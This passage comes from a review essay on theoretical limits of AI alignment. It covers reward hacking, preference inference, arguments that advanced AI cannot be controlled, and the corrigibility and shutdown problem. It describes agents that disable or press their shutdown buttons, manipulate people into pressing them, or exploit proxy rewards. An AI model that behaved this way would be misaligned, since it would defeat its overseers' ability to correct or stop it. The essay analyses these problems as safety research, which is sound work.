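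Eckersley argues that some AI systems already choose between populations, although the stakes are lower. For example, a system that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests trades off people's lifespans, quality of life and fertility.

Eckersley proposes building systems whose objectives keep some uncertainty, and proves how much they need. If a system leaves some comparisons open, it has to leave at least two of the four open, because any three settle the fourth. If it assigns probabilities to different rankings, at least one principle must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated, because every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%. For a cycle with n steps, the minimum is 1/n.

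Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems shouldn't have utility functions. The theorems don't require this, since we could instead give up one of the principles. Some philosophers reject the fourth and accept that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better than A. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while people disagree about it. That is a reasonable worry, but a system with an uncertain objective still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could ask people, choose at random or do nothing, and accepts that none of these is ideal.

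A different response is to look for a fair process instead of the right values. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from such a process. Großmann objects that we would then have to define a fair process. That is true, but it may be easier than finding the right values. People with very different values often accept the result of an election, although no voting system meets all of Arrow's conditions. The process could also produce a few principles that most people find acceptable, without ranking every possible outcome.

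### Learning values from behaviour

If people can't state their values, perhaps an AI system could infer them from what people do, but people make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. They assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, and ask whether it can work out the reward function.

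Without further assumptions, it can't. Suppose Maya always eats cake at parties and fruit at home. Here are three pairs that fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Reward function | Planner | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is | Nothing matters to Maya |
| 1 for cake at parties and fruit at home, 0 for anything else | Chooses the action with the highest reward | Maya is already doing exactly what she wants |
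| −1 for cake at parties and fruit at home, 0 for anything else | Chooses the action with the lowest reward | Maya would be better off doing anything else |

A friend of Maya's would probably give a fourth explanation: she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation at parties. An AI that accepted this explanation would help her avoid the cake, while one that accepted the second might order more of it. Watching Maya for longer won't show which one is right, because all four predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an AI does without knowing which is right, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

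The main result of the paper is that we can't identify the right pair by choosing the simplest one that fits, as we often do with theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, we can compute Maya's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of the three pairs in the table takes only a few more lines of code than the behaviour, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

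The friend's explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify Maya's biases in detail, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the friend's explanation is more complex, but they don't prove it. Even if they were wrong, simplicity wouldn't identify the right reward function. We can reverse both the reward function and the planner in the friend's explanation, so that Maya wants to eat unhealthily and usually acts against her wishes. This explanation fits her behavior just as well and is about equally simple.

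Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is no reason for despair. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A few modest assumptions would settle Maya's case:

- People want something, which rules out the first pair.
- People don't systematically act against their own wishes, which rules out the third pair and the reversed version of the friend's explanation.
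- What people say on reflection is good evidence of what they want. If Maya says that she regrets the cake, this favours her friend's explanation over the second pair.

Maya's behaviour, including what she says, can't establish any of these assumptions, because a suitable version of each pair would fit it. But this seems a weak objection to such plausible assumptions. A bigger worry is that we might choose the wrong ones. Some existing methods, for example, assume that people's mistakes are random, so they treat a mistake someone keeps making as a preference.

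It may also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. These opposite wishes lead to the same call, but she would need different information to act on each, so someone who could follow her reasoning could tell them apart. But to do this with a real brain, we would have to know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob.

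### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

Even when we know what we want, we may be unable to measure it, so developers often train a system on a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the first but lower on the second, and unhackable otherwise.

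A proxy is trivially unhackable if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which makes it as good as the true reward. The question is whether any other proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen lowers a policy's score by at most 1, which can turn a one-room difference into a tie but can't reverse it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning both of the other rooms.

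The first proxy, which was unhackable, becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. If the robot cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing, it scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

More generally, if two non-constant reward functions are unhackable over all randomised policies, then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both.

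1. We can mix the best and worst policies by following the best one with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Every possible score lies between theirs, so any policy p has the same score as some mixture on the first reward function, and as some mixture on the second.
2. If these two mixtures are different, choose a third mixture halfway between them. It scores higher than p on one reward function and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable.
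3. Since the pair is unhackable, the two mixtures must be the same for every policy. The reward functions therefore rank all policies identically.

This argument covers policies that can choose at the start which of two plans to follow. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend the result to policies that choose independently at each step. The result still holds if we consider only policies close to optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

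Over a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided the policies don't all behave the same. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. They must tie before they swap, and the reward at which they tie is an unhackable proxy because it loses a distinction between policies without reversing one. In the robot example, we can lower the reward for the kitchen from 1 to 0 without reversing any ranking. At 0, cleaning the kitchen ties with doing nothing. Below 0, doing nothing becomes better, and the proxy is hackable.

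The two theorems are compatible because a finite set of policies has gaps between its scores, so a small enough error in the proxy need not reverse the ranking of any two policies. Randomised policies fill in all the gaps. But the positive theorem guarantees very little. Its proxy might differ from the true reward only by treating two almost equally good policies as equal, and the proof starts from the true reward, which the developers couldn't measure.

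The negative theorem is also less alarming than it sounds, because one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and well on the true reward, but we don't need to worry about a robot doing this by accident. They still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which seems too strong because they also point out that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

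*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition, under which a proxy is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than an existing base policy. Suppose our robot's base policy is to clean each room half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5. The best policies for the first proxy always clean the attic and the bedroom, so they earn at least 2, and the proxy isn't hackable in this sense even with randomised policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method produces can't be hacked in this way. Whether a safe proxy exists therefore depends a lot on whether the proxy must never mislead us or its best policy only has to do no worse than the base policy.

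### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a list of objectives. It proves lower bounds on this communication that grow with the number of objectives and the number of parties, however much computing power each party has.

A simple case shows why a bound of this kind must exist. Suppose an AI system has to match a person's answers to M yes-or-no questions, and no answer gives any information about the others. Then the person has to communicate at least M bits, because there are 2ᴹ possible sets of answers. This is easy for a thousand questions, but a separate question for every possible situation described by 100 bits would require about 10³⁰ bits.

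These bounds concern how much effort agreement takes, so they don't show that agreement is impossible. They also describe the worst case, and real values have some structure. For example, someone who objects to one kind of cruelty will probably object to others. The bounds are a good argument against trying to specify everything people care about, and in favour of agreeing on a short list of priorities.

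### Ants aligning humans

So far we have assumed that people can at least understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what happens if they can't. The chapter presents seven short memoirs by imagined humans whom ants have somehow managed to align with ant interests. It assumes that the technical problems are solved and asks whether the ants would be happy with the result.

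In the first memoir, humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants, but they never develop science and don't know what to do when a disease wipes out whole colonies. In another, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they set up huge anteater farms. Safer arrangements also have drawbacks. Humans who are only allowed to give the ants information can't explain infectious disease to them. Humans who are only allowed to take actions that ants would recognise can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal. Humans who are allowed to do anything except change the ants' way of life end up filling the galaxy with laboratories to protect one species on one planet.

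In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. But an ant that could understand this would be a very different creature, and it isn't clear that there is any fact about what the actual ants would want.

Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory. He suspects many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that far exceeds us only in certain abilities, or one whose discoveries we could follow with enough effort. Aligning an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants might be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy.

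The analogy in this argument is unfair to humans in one important way, because unlike ants, we can state general principles. A patient can ask a doctor for a cure without knowing any pharmacology, and "cure our diseases" covers treatments that nobody has thought of yet. This works as long as we would recognise the result as a cure. General principles are less helpful when the options are so strange that our concepts don't clearly apply to them. A judge function would still return true or false in such cases, so "aligned" would keep its formal meaning, but we would have no good reason to think that a result of "true" reflected anything we want.

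## Arguments that no controllable advanced AI can exist

The theorems about verification and human values leave open whether people could build and control some particular advanced AI. Several researchers argue that this is impossible. Their claim covers every possible design, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so it needs much stronger support than a theorem about a single test, and one counterexample would refute it.

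### Four kinds of control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued at greatest length that advanced AI cannot be controlled. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps that definition. Both concentrate on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, since anyone who could control that could also control something simpler. But if nobody can control the hardest system, simpler ones may still be controllable, and Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He expects that technology will eventually force us to face the hardest case.

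Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what the car does next:

- **Explicit control.** The car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control.** It stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- **Aligned control.** It guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control.** It doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

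He argues that none of these provides both control and safety with certainty. Against explicit control, he offers the paradox of an AI given the order "Disobey!" Whether the AI obeys or disobeys, it violates the order and is therefore out of control.

The order "Disobey!" is paradoxical, but this is a poor reason to worry about the AI. A soldier couldn't carry it out either, and an army doesn't lose control of its soldiers because an officer could shout it at them. Yampolskiy contrasts the order with "draw a four-sided triangle", which merely asks for something impossible. The two seem alike for the purposes of control, because neither describes anything that a person could want and fail to get. The AI can reply that the order makes no sense. Paradoxes like this are presumably the "degenerate conditions" mentioned in his survey with Brcic.

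In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what we would wish if we knew more and thought faster. He objects that people changed in this way would no longer be us, and that they might have values we would reject or even conclude that it is better for nobody to exist. This is a good objection to the proposal. He also argues that a superintelligent adviser with the same values as ours wouldn't be very useful. But a doctor and a patient can both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows more about the disease.

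Yampolskiy gives very little argument against implicit and aligned control. He describes them as trade-offs between the two extremes that guarantee neither control nor safety. A commenter on *limits to the controllability of agi*, a forum post by Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen summarising the paper, objected that it gives no support for the claim that nothing between the extremes can work. The objection seems right. A car that waits for a safe place to stop takes away a few seconds of the passenger's control, but most passengers would prefer it to one that stops in the fast lane.

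Yampolskiy identifies one real conflict. If control means that people's orders always prevail, and safety means that nobody gets hurt, we can't have both once somebody orders the AI to hurt someone. An AI that resists malicious people also takes some freedom away from everyone else. Großmann cites a more precise version by Mattsson and colleagues, who show in a game-theoretic model that if an AI can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps benign users also helps malicious ones. But this is a conflict between two absolute requirements, and we routinely compromise on both. For example, banks refuse some transactions that customers ordered themselves, and few people conclude that they have lost control of their money.

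### Unsolvable sub-problems

Most of Yampolskiy's case consists of impossibility results from other fields. He connects them to AI with the general rule that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving a sub-problem known to be unsolvable.

The rule is valid, but it applies only if we need to solve the sub-problem in the general form that is unsolvable. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. But an engineer who only needs to know whether 6x + 9y = 20 has one can easily show that it doesn't, because the left side is always a multiple of 3 and 20 isn't.

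Rice's theorem is a case of this kind. In Von Wendt and Ellen's summary, the argument is that we can't automatically test candidate AI systems for safety because we can't test arbitrary programs for non-trivial properties. CSER's reply to the containment theorem applies here too. Developers can discard the candidates they can't verify, and they need only one that they can. To prove that they will never find one, Yampolskiy would need an argument about every candidate, which undecidability doesn't provide.

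The results Yampolskiy takes from control theory have a different weakness. Under Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But he and Brcic point out in their survey that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and that "sufficiently good regulators need not be optimal". For example, a thermostat can keep a house warm without a model of the people who open the windows.

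Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby on regulators that detect disturbances only through their own errors, as a simple thermostat does. If such a thermostat held the temperature perfectly constant, it would not receive the information about the cold outside that it needs to do so. A perfect thermostat of this type is therefore impossible, but one that stays within a degree is easy to build.

These results rule out perfect control. To reach his conclusion, Yampolskiy also needs the premise that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept as stated, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is far better than a one-in-ten chance. In their summary, von Wendt and Ellen seem to agree that safety comes in degrees, since they encourage researchers to make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. Yet they also claim that we will never find a safe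 design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist", which the paper does not establish.

Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky describes what an impossibility proof would have to establish. It might show, for instance, that no AI can modify itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable and its total probability of failure low. Yampolskiy's own results concern whether that probability can be zero, rather than whether it can be low.

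In the same paper, Yampolskiy quotes an earlier writer's argument about the "global" control problem, which is to prevent any advanced AI anywhere from escaping human control. If a company built an AI with proven safety properties, somebody could extract the program, strip out the safeguards and distribute the result too widely for anyone to recall it. This is a serious policy problem, although the argument assumes that nothing would stop that person. But the argument starts from an AI that people have proved safe, so it can't be evidence that no such AI is possible.

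### The survey's five classes

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility theorems they consider relevant to AI into five classes. They trace most of the theorems to a mismatch in size, such as having only a finite amount of experience with which to identify one of infinitely many theories.

| Class | Source of the limit | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Proofs and programs can't settle every question | Rice's theorem |
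| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Limits on inferring preferences |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many different theories | "No free lunch" theorems |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | A solution takes too much time or memory | Intractability of bottom-up ethics |

The classes differ a lot in how much they rule out. The no-free-lunch theorems, for example, show that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Real problems have much more structure, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note in their survey that some methods then do better than others. They also warn that some theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

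They conclude that the deductive theorems "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is true if a guarantee means a method that can certify any system, but it is too strong as a claim about each individual system, as the tic-tac-toe program shows. A proof about a program doesn't guarantee that the computer running it won't overheat, but that uncertainty also affects bridges and aircraft and has nothing to do with undecidability.

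### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's more recent version of the argument adds that control must last forever. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down prominent commentators' arguments into premises, reconstructs it from an interview. The argument compares controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. It says control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs at the start and none for a century or more, and that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Unlike a cybersecurity mistake, it adds, a mistake that caused extinction would leave no chance to recover.

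The analogy with perpetual motion machines is weaker than it looks. Physicists reject every design for one without inspecting it because conservation of energy applies to all of them, but nobody knows of a similar law about safety. The premise about bugs is a generalisation from past software, and most bugs don't kill anyone.

The argument is right that a small risk adds up if it stays constant. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten thousand every year, the total over ten thousand years is about 63%. But if the chance starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Whether people could reduce the risk that quickly is an open question about engineering and politics, which the argument doesn't settle.

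A more technical premise is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment, so nobody can maintain a guarantee about its properties. This is a good objection to guarantees that depend on inspecting the code. The wrapper described earlier checks outputs instead, so the location of the core's code doesn't matter, though the judge function would have to detect outputs that would build a second system outside the wrapper.

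### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A much more rigorous result comes from Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in the title, which they define as follows:

- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" whenever it likes.
- A group of people **trusts** the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
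- A system is a **human-level reasoner** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

An earlier version of the paper used "safe" and "artificial general intelligence" for the first and last of these, which made the theorem sound much broader.

The simplest form of the proof resembles Pérez-Acle's proof that every sound rulebook omits a safe program. An AI system A reports whether programs always stop. A program G queries A about G itself, loops forever if A reports that G always stops, and otherwise stops. An accurate A can't report that G always stops, because G would then loop forever, so G stops. People who trust A can work out that G always stops, but A can't report it, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

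This proof assumes that A always finishes, since otherwise G might wait forever for an answer. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this assumption with a program that receives a program P and a supposed record of A examining P, and checks the record step by step. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying P, their program runs P on this same input and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, their program only runs programs that stop, so it always stops too. But A cannot certify it. If A did, we could give the program its own code and the record of that certification, and its output would have to be "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

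The same method also works for planning and for deciding whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A never enters one itself. With a time limit of T steps, it gives a version of Pérez-Acle's budget theorem. In this version, people who trust A can quickly prove that some program won't stop within T steps, but A can't give the same answer without running for nearly T steps.

Relaxing the requirement of accuracy doesn't remove the problem. If A's answers vary from run to run, the proportion of runs in which it answers "halts" can be treated as its confidence. Panigrahy and Sharan call A calibrated if, whenever it doesn't abstain, this confidence is within 25 percentage points of the true probability of halting. But a program can run A on its own code many times, loop forever if "halts" seems to be the answer more than half the time, and stop otherwise. If A answers "halts"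 80% of the time, the program almost never stops, and if A answers "halts" 30% of the time, the program almost always stops. In both cases A's confidence is off by far more than 25 points. At exactly 50%, the program usually goes on sampling forever, so A's confidence is again too high. A therefore has to abstain every time, and the program then stops with a probability of at least 99%.

### Would a human pass?

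The proofs are correct, so the theorem's importance depends on its definitions. Suppose Alice never makes a false claim about programs, and Bob trusts her. A program displays a prompt on Alice's terminal asking whether the program will stop. If she types yes within a day, it loops forever; otherwise, it stops. Alice can't truthfully type yes, so Bob can work out that the program will stop. Under the theorem's definitions, Alice is therefore not a human-level reasoner, even though she is human.

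The definition requires a system to match every human on every instance, so even an accurate and trusted person would not meet it if a program could consult them in this way. Alice can whisper the answer to Bob without typing it, whereas anyone with A's code can run it inside a program and see what A would have told Bob. Alice has this advantage because people are hard to copy, not because of how well she reasons.

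As with the rulebook, Bob relies on trust, not better reasoning. A may be able to prove that G stops if A is accurate. Bob trusts A to be accurate, so he concludes that G stops. If his trust is misplaced, his conclusion may be false, so he doesn't really have a proof. A can't safely draw the same conclusion, because announcing it would make it false.

Panigrahy and Sharan anticipate some of this. They distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human insight surpasses any machine, and mention the standard objection to that argument, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. They also accept that their result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. More speculatively, they suggest that programs that consult a general-purpose AI about themselves may not be so unusual.

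The theorem is fairly reassuring about control. Given G, an accurate system answers "don't know", as we would want a careful adviser to do. A system could surpass every human at science and engineering, never mislead anyone and deserve our trust, yet fail the definition only because of programs that contain a copy of it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

### Machines that maintain themselves

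Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry defend an argument that has little to do with undecidability. They call it substrate needs convergence, and it is supposed to apply even to a superintelligence that starts out sharing our goals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets it out in nine steps:

1. No system can fully sense, model or control its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
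3. Some of its parts will therefore come to act in ways that favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours these parts over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Growth-oriented parts and goals gradually replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of machines are incompatible with those of biological life. Making silicon wafers, for instance, involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill us.
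8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The machines eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values people gave them.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the argument, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it. The argument applies only to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time, so it doesn't cover an AI that relies on people for electricity or spare parts, however intelligent it is.

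The early steps are easy to accept. A system inside the universe can't model all of it, and some errors are inevitable. The argument depends mostly on step 5, as both supporters and critics in the comments agree. The summary doesn't try to prove this step, only to show that the argument is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a supporter replied that people would first need to spend time understanding the shape of the argument. That may be true, but step 5 is a conjecture until someone publishes the proof.

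The summary supports this claim with an analogy. We can predict the pressure of a gas because the random movements of its molecules average out, but we can't make long-range predictions for three bodies orbiting one another, because small errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, a superintelligence can't control the effects of its actions.

However, some systems can be controlled without predicting their behavior far ahead. Under the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, small errors in the James Webb Space Telescope's orbit grow exponentially. Engineers keep the telescope in place by measuring its position and firing its thrusters every few weeks. They have to correct errors faster than the errors grow, but they don't need to know where the telescope would drift in ten years.

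Supporters reasonably answer that the engineers in this kind of example know what to measure. They cite the Boeing aircraft that lost a door plug in flight, even though the company and its regulator had inspection procedures meant to prevent such accidents. A superintelligence that kept learning and rebuilding itself would face new ways to fail, and it might not know where to look for them. But the Boeing accident shows only that control sometimes fails, while Step 5 requires that it must fail, and by enough to let selection take over.

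The summary also compares growth-oriented parts with cancer cells, some of which escape the immune system. This comparison can support either side, because whales have far more cells than people but don't seem to get more cancer, which suggests that a larger system can have better defences. None of the nine steps includes a rate. One commenter asks whether the process would finish before the heat death of the universe, and the summary's author replies that the argument doesn't assume such long timescales. Without a rate, though, it is hard to know how much the conclusion should worry us.

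Another commenter argues that if the argument is correct and people can work out that an aligned superintelligence will drift, the superintelligence can work this out too. If it cares about us, it will then shut itself down or otherwise prevent the outcome. The commenter compares it to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon.

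Defenders reply that this assumes too much, because the system may be aligned only briefly, or may also care about something else, such as its own successors, and decide to carry on. The reply is sound for a system that is only partly aligned. But the argument is meant to hold whatever the system's initial values are, so it must also cover a system that puts human survival first. That system could refuse to become self-sufficient, or limit its own growth and use the freed resources for checks. If only shutting down would work, the narrow conclusion that no self-sufficient system would both last and remain safe still holds, but nobody would have to die. Whether the milder precautions would be enough again depends on step 5.

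### A balance of misaligned agents

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently general AI will behave in undecidable ways. They conclude that misalignment is inevitable and full control impossible. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, combines theorem and experiment, and appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026.

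The conclusion is stronger than undecidability justifies. If a system can run any program, no algorithm can answer every question about its behaviour, but some questions may still be easy to answer, such as whether the variant of HaltHarm that only prints its result is harmless.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose accepting misalignment and running many agents with different objectives, such as maximising welfare, following strict rules or seeking the truth. The agents most favourable to people would cooperate to stop any other from dominating. There would be no central coordinator, since that would be one more uncontrollable agent. But one machine can simulate the whole group, so if undecidability makes a single agent uncontrollable, it makes the group uncontrollable too. The group might still make disaster less likely, but a single agent can also be fairly safe in that sense.

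In the experiment, language models held ten ethical debates, which produced 1,029 comments. Proprietary models debated with a human expert who made provocative arguments. Open models debated with two other open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, which acted as provocateurs. Each debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. The researchers measured changes of opinion with an index that combines the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of the comments. The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions and stayed within a few themes, while the open models changed theirs often and reached more than 12 clusters of meaning.

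The models' changes of opinion don't confirm the theorem, and undecidability would still hold if every model had kept the same opinion throughout. The experiment is also hard to use as a comparison of models, because the two groups faced different provocateurs. The open models may have shifted more because their provocateurs were two chatbots, which don't tire. The proprietary group also included LLaMA, its most easily influenced model, even though LLaMA's weights are publicly available.

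The debates also don't test the proposal. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret the variety among the open models as resilience, but they didn't measure harm, and no agent tried to take control of anything. One could just as easily read the result as a warning, since a couple of contrarian agents changed the opinions of most of the others. They also report that the provocateurs amplified riskier positions on subjects such as euthanasia.

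### Aligned parts and harmful wholes

In a November 2026 paper, Großmann argues that alignment is ill-defined, that we couldn't solve it even if we defined it, and that solving it wouldn't be enough.

Alignment is hard to define partly because a system's known effects and the standards for judging it change over time. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, and language models based on it later did severe harm. If we judge alignment by eventual consequences, the system was misaligned, although nobody at the time could have known. Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance, but targets change, and AI can contribute to that. For example, if people who talk to AI systems every day become more willing to let them act independently, the systems will have changed the standard by which people judge them. This is a good reason to review the target regularly, but it doesn't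 make the current one impossible to meet.

The claim that alignment is unsolvable relies mainly on worst-case theorems and on the failures of current training methods. Großmann defends a much weaker position than the paper's title suggests, accepting that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions and denying only that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment under open-ended conditions.

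The claim that alignment is insufficient is more distinctive. Suppose a thousand households each have an assistant that charges the car as cheaply as possible. Electricity is cheapest at 2 a.m., so every assistant starts then. At 7 kilowatts each, they draw 7,000 kilowatts from a local network that can supply 3,000, and the neighbourhood loses power even though every assistant did what its owner wanted.

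Großmann cites several studies in which groups of AI agents behaved differently from individual agents. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than individual agents but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues showed that conformity can push a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each would take by default. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

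The charging example needs no such caveat, and it shows that a guarantee for each part doesn't automatically extend to the whole. The whole can still have a guarantee, since the network would be safe if every assistant also had to stay below 3 kilowatts. Großmann answers that the problem then reappears one level up, when the group interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives.

That may be so, but the problems at the higher levels often arise even when AI is under control. In another of Großmann's examples, hackers attacking an unfamiliar system ask an aligned AI to explain the system's architecture, interpret some logs and adapt a piece of code. Each request is permissible, and the AI meets its target and does what its users ask, but together its answers make the break-in possible.

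## Agents that accept shutdown, with proofs in both directions

Control covers many things, but the ability to switch an agent off is narrow enough that researchers have proved both negative and positive theorems about it. An agent that lets people correct it or shut it down is corrigible. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the version of the problem that most later work uses. They want an agent with five properties:

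1. It shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any helpers or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Getting a simple program to accept shutdown is easy. It becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to disable the off button or talk people out of pressing it. Such an agent has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off.

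### Paying an agent to shut down

One obvious repair is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it keeps working, people will press the button with probability one half, and it costs the agent 1 to disable the button or press it. Its average earnings depend on the reward for shutting down:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
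| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

An agent will disable its shutdown button if the reward for being shut down is too low, and press the button itself if the reward is too high. If it can't reach the button, it might do something harmful to make people press it. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless defend building agents that want to be shut down, and argue that they can overcome this problem.

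A reward of exactly 10 works here, but the right amount changes whenever the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore study utility indifference, a method due to Stuart Armstrong. The method adjusts the shutdown reward so that, whatever the agent does first, the agent expects the same reward whether or not people press the button. The agent then never gives up reward to change the chance of a press. But it also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two problems.

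The first concerns helpers. If the agent is writing software for construction machinery, it won't make even a small sacrifice to ensure the machinery obeys shutdown commands, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever goes wrong after the button is pressed. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by distinguishing an agent's decision to obey from whether a shutdown happens, since helpers built earlier may keep running.

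The other problem is that the agent tries to manage the news, by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10 when the button isn't pressed. The adjustment also gives it 10 when the button is pressed, so it builds the arm.

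These theorems rule out particular repairs, and Soares and colleagues conclude only that the problem is wide open. They also doubt that penalties for deception would work, because the agent would still have reason to look for manipulation that the penalties don't cover.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise what a person values but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

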